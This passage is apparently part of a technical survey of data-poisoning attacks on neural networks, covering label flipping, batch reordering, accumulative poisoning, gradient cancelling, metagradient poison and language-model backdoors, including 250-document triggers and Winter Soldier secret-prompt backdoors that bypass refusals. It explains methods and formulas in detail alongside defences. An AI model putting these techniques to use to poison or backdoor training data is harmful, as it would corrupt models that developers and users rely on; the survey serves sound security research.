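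El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that, for a single step of softmax regression under averaging, no other choice within the budget gives a lower inner product. Each flip contributes separately under averaging, so the attacker only has to sort the gains. Over a whole training run, flips at one step change the weights and therefore the gains available later. Finding the best sequence would mean searching through combinations of flips at every step, and nobody has shown how close the greedy rule comes to it.

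The formula also shows that false labels can lower the inner product by at most $\sqrt2\,kb\,\lVert G\rVert$, if pictures have length 1 and we ignore the biases. They can therefore turn the step uphill only if the honest gradient's length, $\lVert G\rVert$, is below $\sqrt2\,kb$, which is 0.07 with 5 per cent false labels and 0.64 with 45 per cent. Above that threshold, they only slow the learner down.

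### How much damage false labels do

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi tested the rule on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with each picture scaled to length 1. They trained for 200 epochs with SGD in batches of 64 and averaged six runs. The chosen flips generally lowered test accuracy more than the same number of random flips, and the damage grew with the number of flips. They conclude that 5 per cent false labels are enough to reduce accuracy or make training unstable. They count a substantial loss of accuracy as an availability attack, which is a much looser standard than a fall to chance-level accuracy. Their learning rate was only 0.001, so some of the lost accuracy may reflect slow learning that more training would correct.

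The rule also worked on a two-layer multilayer perceptron (a fully connected network). The attacker can treat the last hidden layer's outputs as $x$ and choose labels for the output layer alone. The proof of optimality doesn't extend to the earlier layer's weights.

For the same share of false labels, $kb$, a larger $k$ often did more harm than a larger $b$. Suppose the attacker may falsify 50 labels out of 1,000. With $k = 0.05$ and $b = 1$, they control only 50 samples and have no others to choose from. With $k = 0.5$ and $b = 0.1$, they can pick the best 50 of 500, and if the gains follow a normal distribution, the top tenth lies on average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. The clearest evidence comes from a simpler task, telling handwritten 0s from 1s, where raising $b$ made little difference when $k$ was small. This is partly because $kb$ can never exceed $k$.

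The researchers also trained the perceptron with two robust aggregation rules, the median and a mean trimmed by 10 per cent at each end. Label flips chosen to defeat plain averaging still lowered accuracy under both rules, and did almost as much damage as the Little is Enough attack. The attacker's gradients were on average only 0.04 to 2.8 per cent longer than honest ones, so a filter on length would not detect them.

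The comparison with Little is Enough may overstate the relative strength of label flipping. The gradient attackers used a fixed multiplier of 3, whereas Bouaziz and colleagues' attacker tunes it to the aggregation rule. The label-flipping budget also counts false labels, while the gradient-attack budget counts malicious clients. At 5 per cent, a batch of 1,600 samples from 100 clients has 80 false labels. These could all belong to five clients, or they could be spread across 80 clients, in which case most clients would send contaminated messages and a median across clients is built to resist only a minority of them.

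An attacker who can't see the weights could train a model on the samples they control and choose label flips for that model. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi suggest this but expect it to be less effective.

False labels can also plant a backdoor. In *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), the attacker falsifies a limited share of the labels, leaves the training pictures unchanged, and adds a trigger to a picture only when using the finished model. The attack may fail if the developer uses elaborate data augmentation, which randomly alters the training pictures, for example by cropping or rotating them.

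### Changing only the order

*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who changes neither the pictures nor the labels and controls only which samples the network trains on and when. The attacker's code sits between the stored data and the network, for example in the operating system, the disk or the program that loads the batches. It doesn't need the network's weights. During the first epoch, it records the batches as it passes them on and trains a small surrogate model on the same data. From the second epoch on, it sorts the data by the surrogate's loss.

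To a first approximation, order makes no difference, because the sum of the gradients is the same in any order. The difference appears in the next term of the expansion. Over $N$ batches, SGD with the learning rate $\eta$ takes the weights from $\theta_1$ to

$$\theta_{N+1} = \theta_1 - \eta\sum_{j}\nabla L_j(\theta_1) + \eta^2\sum_{j}\sum_{i<j}\nabla^2 L_j(\theta_1)\,\nabla L_i(\theta_1) + \dots$$

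The matrix $\nabla^2 L_j$ describes how the gradient of batch $j$ changes as the weights move, and the double sum covers the batches $i$ that came before batch $j$.

A one-weight model that predicts $y$ as $wx$ starts at $w = 1$ and trains with a learning rate of 0.1. Sample A is $x=1$, $y=2$, and sample B is $x=2$, $y=0$. Training on A first moves $w$ to 1.1, and B then moves it to 0.66. In the opposite order, $w$ goes to 0.6 and then to 0.74. The final weights differ by 0.08, and this gap comes entirely from the $\eta^2$ term. At a learning rate of 0.01, each step is about a tenth as long, but the gap is a hundredth as large.

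How much order can matter also depends on the type of loss function. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) cites a result comparing how fast SGD converges with the best order and with a random one. The advantage of the best order ranges from exponential to none.

Shumailov and colleagues compared two versions of the attack. Reordering changes the order of the batches but not their contents. Reshuffling moves samples between batches so that those with similar losses end up together. The table gives test accuracy for two image tasks and for AGNews, a collection of news articles labelled by topic. Each batch held 32 samples, and each range covers four sorting schemes. "Stored" means the attacker replayed the data recorded in the first epoch, and "fresh" means the pipeline drew and augmented the data anew in every epoch.

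| Dataset | No attack | Reordering, stored | Reordering, fresh | Reshuffling, stored | Reshuffling, fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 78.2–79.7% | 89.4–90.3% | 26.1–31.0% | 10.6–35.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.6% | 51.5–54.0% | 72.4–74.9% | 18.0–31.4% | 56.6–62.4% |
| AGNews | 90.9% | 90.4–91.8% | 90.1–91.0% | 56.5–89.2% | 49.7–88.5% |

Reordering whole batches does almost no harm when the data are fresh. In the stored version, the network trains on the same crops and rotations in every epoch, so it loses the benefit of augmentation, which probably explains most of the damage. On CIFAR-10, reordering raised training accuracy from 95.5 to over 99 per cent while test accuracy fell, as expected if the network memorised the repeated images. Reordering did no damage on the news articles, which were not augmented in this way. The stored version also keeps the same samples together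 in every epoch, which may have contributed to the damage.

Reshuffling alone can disrupt training. Sorting by loss produces lopsided batches whose gradients differ far more from the overall gradient than those of random batches, and the theory predicts a stronger effect when batches vary more. Shumailov and colleagues report the best result of each run, and say that with stored data this came from the first epoch, before the attack began, so even the best checkpoint was a barely trained network. For almost all of the remaining training, the image classifiers did little better than guessing.

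The CIFAR-10 experiments favoured the attacker because they used Adam with a learning rate of 0.1, a hundred times the usual default. The researchers found that the attack works only if the learning rate is high enough, so an ordinary rate might have weakened it. Each figure also comes from a single run, and the news results vary by as much as 15 points between runs.

The attacker doesn't have to interfere throughout. In another experiment, the attack lasted only for the tenth epoch and the learner then trained on randomly ordered data again. One of these attacks, which only reordered batches, still left accuracy 3 points lower at epoch 100. The worst case was an epoch in which every batch contained a single class. (The researchers call such delays attacks on availability, and use "integrity" for the loss of accuracy described above.)

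### Imitating poison with real samples

An attacker who can choose the contents of a batch can also try to produce a particular gradient. Bouaziz and colleagues do this by adjusting pixels, but here the attacker can only select from the training samples. To plant a backdoor, Shumailov and colleagues computed the gradient of pictures carrying a trigger, drew 300 random batches of clean pictures, and trained the network on the batch with the most similar gradient.

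After the attack on CIFAR-10, a flag-like pattern over the whole picture made the network predict the attacker's class in 91 per cent of cases when the attacker could see the weights. The rate was 99.7 per cent when the network had trained on pictures that contained a trigger. An attacker with only a surrogate model succeeded in 49 to 68 per cent of cases, depending on batch size. A trigger of nine white lines worked in 34 per cent of cases with access to the weights and 18 per cent without, where guessing would give 10 per cent. Success also varied widely with the target class, and the 91 per cent figure had a standard deviation of 13 points.

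Shumailov and colleagues argue that enough random draws will approximate any gradient if the gradients vary in every direction, which they can't do in a large network. A dataset of 50,000 pictures yields at most 50,000 independent gradients, but even the small network of Bouaziz and colleagues has 1.6 million weights, and therefore 1.6 million directions. The backdoor results show that a rough match can still be good enough for some triggers.

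Another obstacle is that an availability attack needs large gradients, which can be hard to match with real samples. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) examines a related problem, in which someone replaces samples in a training record with others that give nearly the same gradient. On a digit classifier, this worked well for samples with small gradients, since any other sample with a small gradient would do. It worked less well for large gradients, which are common early in training, because no other real sample had a similar gradient.

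*Augmentation Backdoors* (2022) gives the attacker slightly more freedom. The attacker hides malicious code in the function that augments the images, and the code uses gradient descent to adjust the augmentation until the batch resembles the triggered one. This produced a closer match than random draws did, and the best backdoor was 5.2 per cent more accurate than the best one made by reordering.

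The natural defence against all attacks on ordering is to check the sampling. Shumailov and colleagues observe that developers rarely test whether batches are random, and recommend that they be able to show where the randomness came from. A developer could fix the random seed in advance and check that the network receives the samples that seed should produce. This would expose reshuffling and selective batches, as long as the attacker doesn't control the check too. Sampling can also go wrong by accident. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) reports that a search of public code on GitHub found about 10,800 files that shuffle the data before dividing them into batches and 290 (2.6 per cent) that form the batches first and so shuffle only whole batches.

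### Preparing the network for one damaging batch

An attacker can also use order to hide an attack until it is too late to react. A service that keeps training on new data may watch its accuracy and stop training when it drops. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack designed for this situation. Over many steps, the attacker feeds the network slightly altered pictures that barely change its accuracy but make it vulnerable to one particular batch, called the trigger batch, that comes afterwards.

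To a first approximation, training on the trigger batch changes the validation loss by $-\eta\,\langle\nabla L_{val},\, \nabla L_T\rangle$, where $L_{val}$ is the loss on validation data and $L_T$ the loss on the trigger batch. Normally the two gradients roughly agree, so the loss falls. The attacker wants weights at which they disagree. At each preparatory step $t$, they therefore alter the pictures so that the batch's gradient aligns with

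$$\nabla L_t + \lambda\,\nabla\langle\nabla L_{val},\, \nabla L_T\rangle ,$$

where $L_t$ is the loss on the unaltered batch. Since training moves against the gradient, the first part keeps the network learning normally and the second drives the inner product down. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between stealth and damage.

Networks that behave identically can react very differently to the same sample. For example, a model with two weights that predicts $y$ as $uvx$ gives the right answer of 1 for $x=1$ both when $u=v=1$ and when $u=10$, $v=0.1$. One training step on the slightly wrong sample $x=1$, $y=0.9$, with a learning rate of 0.1, moves the first model's prediction from 1 to 0.98. In the second model, the derivative with respect to $v$ is ten times as large because it is proportional to $u$, so $v$ drops from 0.1 to 0 and the prediction falls to 0.

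Pang and colleagues first trained a residual network on clean CIFAR-10 pictures until it reached 83.4 per cent accuracy, and then began the attack. All labels stayed correct, and the attacker could change each pixel value only by a fixed amount. The table gives the change in accuracy caused by the single step on the trigger batch, in percentage points:

| Largest change per pixel (scale 0 to 1) | Altered trigger batch alone | After preparation | After preparation, with the trigger updated throughout |
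|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | −1.3 | −3.3 | −5.3 |
| 16/255 | −2.5 | −3.5 | −8.9 |
| 0.1 | −2.9 | −6.9 | −11.0 |

Preparation multiplies the damage, but the network remains usable. After preparation, even a clean trigger batch lowered accuracy by 4 points, when it would otherwise have raised it by 0.7. The drop reached 12 points in some further runs, but the experimenters had also raised the learner's momentum from 0.9 to 1.1, which an attacker who only supplies pictures can't do. The attacker altered every picture in the preparatory batches in these runs. In a separate comparison, altering only a tenth of them cut the drop from 12 to 6 points.

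The much larger drop described in the paper's introduction comes from a gradient attack. In a simulation of federated learning, the attacker altered gradients for 1,000 steps, and one clean batch then reduced accuracy from 82.1 to 27.7 per cent. The server had clipped the altered gradients to a length of 10. Under the same limit, a single false step without that preparation lowered accuracy only to 72.1 per cent, so most of the drop depended on the preparation. Clipping to a length of 0.1 kept accuracy at 81 per cent, but stricter clipping also slows normal training. No experiment shows that altered pictures could cause a drop this large.

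Pang and colleagues measure accuracy immediately after the trigger batch, so it is unclear how fast further training would repair the damage. Going back to a recent checkpoint might not help, because any version saved late in the preparation has good accuracy but is already vulnerable. The developer would have to return to one saved before the preparation began, and no drop in accuracy would mark that point. Four anomaly detectors also scored the prepared pictures as more normal than ordinary poisoned pictures. *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023), a later study of how to detect the attack, attributes its stealth to spreading the poisoning over many states of the model, so that no sample needs a conspicuous change.

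### The access each attack needs

All these attackers have a narrower feasible set than Bouaziz and colleagues' attacker, but more power in other respects:

| Attack | Knowledge | Interventions | Permitted samples | Share of the batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafted samples (Bouaziz and colleagues) | Weights, but not the honest batch | Every step | Any valid picture, any label | 1–48% |
| Label flipping (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi) | Weights and the clean gradient | Every step | Given pictures, any label | Up to 45% of labels false |
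| Reshuffling (Shumailov and colleagues) | Only the data passing through | One epoch, or all after the first | Unaltered samples | All of it |
| Accumulative poisoning with pictures (Pang and colleagues) | Weights, validation data and the trigger batch | Every step up to the trigger | Slightly altered pictures, correct labels | 10–100% |

Label flipping comes closest to a pure restriction of the original attack, since the only new ability it gives the attacker is seeing the clean gradient. Unlike adding a sample, however, flipping a label also removes the contribution that the correctly labeled sample would have made.

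Reshuffling requires the least knowledge but the most control, because the attacker decides the contents of every batch. It is therefore not comparable with Little is Enough, which needed only 1 per cent of each batch under SGD. Malicious code in the data loader could usually alter the pictures as well, but an attacker might only reorder them for stealth, because a developer who compares every file with the original dataset will find no difference.

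## What can poison achieve if it is fixed before training starts?

Most attackers can't interfere with the training process. For example, an attacker might post pictures on the web for a developer to collect, which supplies a fixed set of samples. The developer shuffles these in with the rest, starts from random weights that the attacker has never seen, and trains for many epochs. In published experiments, poisoning 2 or 3 per cent of the data in this way has lowered the accuracy of deep image classifiers, but not to near chance level. Fixed poison works much better when the attacker only wants to cause one wrong prediction or plant a hidden trigger.

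### How a sample loses its effect

A crafted sample affects training through its gradient, which changes as the weights change. In particular, the gradient shrinks as the network learns the sample. If the probability of the sample's label rises from 0.1 to 0.99 in a two-class network, the factor $q - e_y$ in the output layer's gradient becomes 90 times shorter. An attacker who acts at every step can replace the sample with one that the network still gets wrong, but a fixed sample is repeated every epoch, and the network eventually memorises it.

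A fixed sample's gradient also changes direction during training, because the earlier layers change and turn the same picture into different features. Suppose a ReLU unit multiplies two pixels, each between 0 and 1, by 3 and −2 and adds the results. The pair (1, 0) produces the largest possible output, 3. If training later moves the weights to −1 and 2, the same pair gives a sum of −1, so the unit outputs 0 and no gradient from the sample passes through it.

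The random starting point can also change the order of the neurons between runs, so a false gradient specified weight by weight for one run would have a different effect in another. A target computed from data, such as the gradient of a particular picture, avoids this problem. If a poisoned sample's gradient matches that target, reordering the neurons rearranges both gradients in the same way, so they still match.

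### Predicting the trained model

To choose fixed poison well, the attacker has to predict which model will result from training on it. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, write this as one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\max_{D_p}\; L(D_v, w_*) \quad\text{where}\quad w_* \in \arg\min_w\; L(D_{tr}\cup D_p,\; w) .$$

$D_{tr}$ is the clean training data, $D_p$ the poison and $D_v$ a set of validation data. The poison doesn't appear in the validation loss and affects it only through the trained weights $w_*$. The attacker therefore needs to know how $w_*$ moves when a poisoned sample changes. If $f$ is the training loss, $\ell$ the validation loss and $x$ the poison, the derivative is

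$$-\,\nabla^2_{xw} f\,\big(\nabla^2_{ww} f\big)^{-1}\,\nabla_w \ell .$$

A model that estimates an average illustrates this formula. It has a single weight $w$ and the loss $\tfrac12(w-y)^2$, and it trains on nine honest samples with the value 2 and one poisoned sample with the value $p$. Training ends at $w = (18+p)/10$, so each unit added to $p$ moves the weight by 0.1. Raising $p$ by 1 changes the slope of the training loss by −1, and the curvature of that loss is 10, so the formula gives the same answer, $-(-1)/10 = 0.1$, without retraining.

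For a deep network, the curvature is an enormous matrix, but the attack avoids computing it by finding the product with $\nabla_w\ell$ iteratively. The attack, called Total Gradient Descent Ascent (TGDA), alternates one step on the poison with 20 training steps on a copy of the victim. A second network produces the poison by altering clean pictures, so a larger poisoned fraction takes no extra time. The attack doesn't change the labels.

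Lu and colleagues added 3 poisoned samples for every 100 clean ones and trained new networks from scratch. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of the residual network ResNet-18 fell from 94.95 to 89.41 per cent, and that of a smaller convolutional network fell from 69.44 to 65.15 per cent. Adding the same number of samples with flipped labels lowered accuracy by only 0.16 and 0.45 points, respectively. The attack on ResNet-18 took 162 hours on eight graphics processors.

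Results on small datasets can make fixed poison look stronger than it is. An older method had worked against networks trained on 1,000 MNIST pictures. When Lu and colleagues ran it on the full dataset, it took 2,153 hours and lowered a convolutional network's accuracy by only 0.09 points. They also found that two older attacks weakened as the training set grew, with the poisoned fraction held at 3 per cent.

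### Steering towards a chosen bad model

A year later, the same researchers tried a different approach, in which the attacker first picks bad weights and then looks for samples that would make training stop there. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) obtains the bad weights by editing a trained network directly. On MNIST, an edit half as large as the weights themselves lowered a convolutional network's accuracy by about 25 points. TGDA had moved the same kind of network's weights farther but lowered its accuracy by 1.1 points, so the difficulty is moving the weights in a harmful direction.

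The second stage is called gradient cancelling. If $g$ is the average clean gradient at the bad weights, $p$ the average poisoned gradient and $\varepsilon$ the number of poisoned samples per clean one, the attacker minimises

$$\tfrac12\,\lVert g + \varepsilon\,p \rVert^2 .$$

If the gradient is zero at the bad weights the attacker has chosen, they meet the halting condition from the arithmetic of false gradients. An attacker who acts at every step could use this condition to freeze the current network. An attacker who fixes the poison before training has to apply it to weights the network doesn't have yet, and hope that training reaches them and stays there. These weights don't change while the attacker searches for poison, so one long search is enough. But a deep network has many points where the gradient vanishes, and training from random weights may settle at a different one.

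### The threshold

Some bad models are out of reach however the attacker designs the samples. The reason is easiest to see in logistic regression with two classes. Write the label as +1 or −1 and multiply it into the input to get $\tilde x$. If $w$ is the bad model, $t = \langle w, \tilde x\rangle$ is positive when that model classifies the sample correctly. The inner product of $w$ with the sample's gradient is

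$$-\frac{t}{1+e^{t}} .$$

Misclassified samples make this positive, without any upper limit. Correctly classified samples make it negative, but never lower than about −0.28, which they reach at $t \approx 1.28$. Beyond that point the model is so confident that the gradient fades away. A bad model misclassifies most clean samples, so their average $\langle w, g\rangle$ is usually positive, and each poisoned sample can offset at most 0.28 of it. The attacker therefore needs

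$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; \tau = \frac{\langle w, g\rangle}{0.28} .$$

Suppose the bad model misclassifies every clean sample with $t = -1$. Each sample then contributes 0.73, and $\tau$ is 2.6, so the attacker needs 2.6 poisoned samples for every clean one, even with unlimited pixel values. But the attacker can choose an easier target by dividing all the weights by 10, which gives a model that makes the same mistakes with less confidence. Now $t$ is −0.1, each clean sample contributes 0.052, and $\tau$ falls to 0.19. The poison has to be more extreme, though, because at the threshold a poisoned sample still needs $t \approx 1.28$, nearly 13 times the size of a clean sample's $t$. A limit on pixel values may rule that out.

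Lu and colleagues observed this effect in practice with logistic regression on MNIST. When they halved the target weights, the threshold fell from 1.15 to 0.54, and the damage from 3 per cent poison rose from 23 to 44 points. Regression with squared error has no threshold, since an attacker can make its gradient arbitrarily large in either direction.

Poisoning a deep network requires reaching a similar threshold on the output layer, but reaching it may not be enough. With ten classes, the proven constant is about 1.1 instead of 0.28, which lowers the threshold to about a quarter of the two-class value. The researchers still report the two-class value because it predicted their results better. For their ResNet-18 target, that value is 1.29, or 129 poisoned samples per 100 clean ones, while the proven minimum is about 33 per 100.

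The threshold limits which models an attacker can reach exactly, but poisoning below it can still do damage. With only 3 poisoned samples per 100, gradient cancelling did not reach the target ResNet-18 model but still lowered accuracy by 13.73 points, compared with 21.69 for the target.

Much of that damage seems to depend on pictures with pixel values outside the valid range. On MNIST, restricting the poison to the range of the clean data cut a convolutional network's accuracy drop from 9.55 to 5.87 points. Sever, a defence that discards samples whose gradients stand out, then recovered 1.5 points. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) found in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* that gradient cancelling lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by less than 1 point when every picture had to be valid. They attribute the difference from the earlier result to this restriction, although their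 training procedure also differed.

### Differentiating through the whole training run

Engstrom and colleagues also built a stronger attack. They treat training as one long calculation from the data to the validation loss, and compute the derivative of that loss with respect to each pixel of the poison, which they call a metagradient. Unlike TGDA's formula, which describes how a minimum of the training loss shifts as the poison changes, a metagradient is computed through the actual training steps, so training doesn't need to have reached a minimum.

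The calculation works backwards from the last step and needs the network's weights at every step. Saving all of them takes too much memory. The researchers' algorithm, REPLAY, saves a few and recreates the others by repeating parts of the training. It stores about $k\log_k T$ sets of weights for $T$ steps and does the work of $1+\log_k T$ training runs, where $k$ is a number the user chooses. With 1,024 steps and $k = 32$, it stores about 64 sets instead of 1,024 and does the work of three training runs. Differentiating twice makes the process slower still.

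Ordinary training also responds so erratically to small changes in the data that its metagradients are often infinite or useless. To smooth the response, the researchers changed the network they attacked by replacing its max pooling with average pooling, moving the normalisation layers before the activations and shrinking the final output.

The attack starts with 1,000 of the 40,000 training pictures, or 2.5 per cent. In each round it trains a new network from random weights on freshly shuffled data, then changes the poisoned pictures slightly in the direction that raises the validation loss. Poison that works only along one path of weights is therefore unlikely to last many rounds. The finished poison lowered accuracy from 92.4 to 78 per cent. The same samples lowered the accuracy of an ordinary version of the network from 92.8 to 82.6 per cent.

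The following results are all for CIFAR-10. "Added" poison is added to the full set of clean data, while "replaced" poison takes the place of clean samples.

| Attack | Poison | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TGDA | 3% added | 94.95% | 89.41% |
| Gradient matching | 3% added | 94.95% | 88.94% |
| Gradient cancelling, pixel values not restricted | 3% added | 94.95% | 81.22% |
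| Gradient cancelling, valid pictures | 2.5% replaced | 92.4% | Over 91% |
| Metagradients, smoothed network | 2.5% replaced | 92.4% | 78% |
| Metagradients, ordinary network | 2.5% replaced | 92.8% | 82.6% |

The metagradient result on the ordinary network is the most informative, because the pictures are valid and the attacker could not redesign the network. Each per cent of poison lowered accuracy by about four points. However, the attacker knew the training data and most of the training procedure. The method also adjusts labels and can spread a label over several classes, which a system that accepts only single-class labels would reject.

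An accuracy of 78 per cent is far above guessing. Little is Enough reduced accuracy to the level of guessing in three of four runs, using 1 per cent of each batch. But it attacked a small network without normalisation layers, so the difference doesn't measure how much an attacker gains by acting at every step. A cleaner comparison would be to save all the samples from a step-by-step attack, shuffle them into the training data of a new network and measure how much of the damage remains.

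### Fewer samples on an easier task

In 2026, Li and colleagues caused a similar loss with a much smaller share of poison, though only on MNIST. They built their samples by gradient inversion on a damaged copy of the network, in which many ReLU units had been pushed towards always outputting zero. They then added 200 of these samples, all with the same label, to 60,000 ordinary pictures and trained a new network on the shuffled data. After five epochs, accuracy was 86 to 88 per cent for most versions of the attack, compared with about 96 per cent without poison.

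A loss of this size is about what we would expect if the network never recognised one of the ten digits, since each digit makes up roughly a tenth of the test pictures. That would also fit the sudden recoveries in some runs, where accuracy jumped by several points within an epoch. Confirming this would require the accuracy for each digit, not only the overall accuracy.

The evidence is limited in other ways too. Each version ran only once, on one fully connected network. Poison labelled as 9s did almost no lasting damage. When Li and colleagues added 200 samples for every digit, a total of 2,000, the network recovered to nearly normal accuracy within the five epochs. Ten times as much poison therefore did less lasting harm, and longer training might also have repaired the other networks.

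### Changing a single prediction

Gradient matching works best when the attacker has a narrower aim. In *Witches' Brew* (2021), the attacker wants the network to give one particular picture $x_t$ the wrong label $y_{adv}$. Training on that pair would do it, but anyone checking the labels could spot the mistake. The attacker instead takes correctly labelled training pictures $x_i$ and makes small changes $\delta_i$ to them, so that their combined gradient points the same way as the gradient of the mislabelled picture:

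$$\min_{\delta}\; 1 - \cos\Big(\nabla_\theta L(x_t, y_{adv}),\; \sum_i \nabla_\theta L(x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)\Big) .$$

The attacker calculates both gradients on a network trained on clean data. If the victim network's weights are similar enough to that network's, an ordinary training step on the altered pictures also makes the victim network more likely to mislabel $x_t$, even though $x_t$ is not in the training data.

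The output layer shows why a single error is easier to cause than a general collapse. If $h_p$ and $h_t$ are the features of a poisoned sample and of the chosen picture, one training step on the poisoned sample, with label $c$, changes the picture's score for $c$ by

$$\eta\,(1-q_c)\,\langle h_p, h_t\rangle ,$$

where $q_c$ is the probability the network gives $c$ on the poisoned sample. The more similar the features, the larger the effect. Honest samples affect the picture in the same way, so those with very different features hardly resist the attack. To make the network fail in general, the attacker has to overcome the gradients of the honest data as a whole.

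The poisoned fraction alone does not show this difference. On CIFAR-10, *Witches' Brew* uses 500 samples, or 1 per cent of the training set, to cause one error, while the 1,000 metagradient samples caused about 1,000 additional errors among 10,000 test pictures. But the attacker in *Witches' Brew* may only make small changes to correctly labelled pictures. An attacker with more freedom can succeed with far fewer samples. In the shopping-records experiment by Hong and colleagues, a single sample was enough nearly half the time.

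Gradient matching is much less effective when the attacker uses it to lower overall accuracy. As the table shows, it lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by about 6 points with 3 per cent poison. Even when Lu and colleagues added as many poisoned samples as there were clean ones, accuracy fell by only 9.8 points. They point out that matching a gradient's direction at one set of weights doesn't guarantee that retraining will lead to the intended model.

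### Language models and the number 250

The earlier figure of 250 documents for a backdoor comes from Souly and colleagues. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per weight (a token is a word or part of one), so larger models received more text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 such documents at random through the training data.

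They measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, as gibberish is. If adding the trigger to a prompt raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50, the attack had visibly worked. With 250 or 500 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

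In what Souly and colleagues call a denial-of-service attack, the model produces gibberish only after the trigger and writes normally otherwise. The attacker needs the normal behaviour, because a developer would notice a broken model. This isn't an availability attack in the sense used for image classifiers, so the result doesn't suggest that 250 documents could ruin a language model.

A model with two weights shows why the number of poisoned samples can matter for a trigger, while their fraction matters for general damage. The first weight multiplies an ordinary feature, and the second multiplies a feature that is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The model trains on one sample at a time with a learning rate of 0.01. Clean samples don't contain the trigger, so their gradient for the second weight is zero. If poisoned samples pull that weight from 0 towards 1, each one closes 1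 per cent of the remaining distance. The weight reaches 0.63 after 100 poisoned samples and 0.92 after 250, whether a million or a hundred million clean samples come in between.

Every clean sample counteracts the poison's effect on the first weight. If clean samples pull the weight towards 0 and poisoned ones pull it towards 1, it settles on average near the poisoned fraction. With 250 poisoned samples, that fraction is about 0.00025 in a dataset of a million samples and 0.0000025 in one of a hundred million. An attacker who wants general damage therefore has to add poisoned samples in proportion to the clean data. For the largest model in the study, 1 per cent of the training text would be 2.6 billion tokens, or about 1.5 million documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used.

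Experiments on simple models also show that a backdoor need not reduce accuracy on inputs without the trigger. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) reports tests on four datasets with 1, 2 and 5 per cent poison, and this accuracy stayed the same in every case. On synthetic data with the strongest trigger, 1 per cent poison caused the intended error 70 per cent of the time, and 5 per cent poison raised this to 92 per cent.

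In a real language model, training on clean text can weaken a backdoor, because the trigger shares weights with everything else the model has learned. Souly and colleagues tested this by continuing to train a model of 6.9 billion weights on clean text. The model had a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, and after at least 1,700 further steps the backdoor worked less reliably. How fast it faded depended on how the poison had been distributed, but the researchers did not draw a general rule from only three cases.

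The number of poisoned samples also mattered most in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a language model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Changing the amount of clean data had little effect on the attack's success. The model still refused harmful requests that lacked the trigger.

### Teaching a response that is not in the data

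These backdoors leave visible evidence in the poisoned documents, where the trigger and the unwanted behaviour appear together. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by making a language model learn a secret response to a secret prompt when neither appears in the training text. The principle is similar to that of *Witches' Brew*. Training on one text can have the same effect on the weights as training on another if their gradients are similar enough.

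Tokens, unlike pixels, can't be changed by small amounts. One workaround is to adjust the probability of every possible token at each position, then draw actual tokens from those probabilities. The resulting text need not be meaningful.

The method required poisoning less than 0.005 per cent of the training tokens, and the models did no worse on standard tests. It is proposed as a way for a dataset's owner to prove that someone trained on it. The probability that a model would give the secret response by chance can be below $10^{-55}$. An attacker could use the same technique to plant a backdoor, and a developer would not find the trigger by searching the training data.
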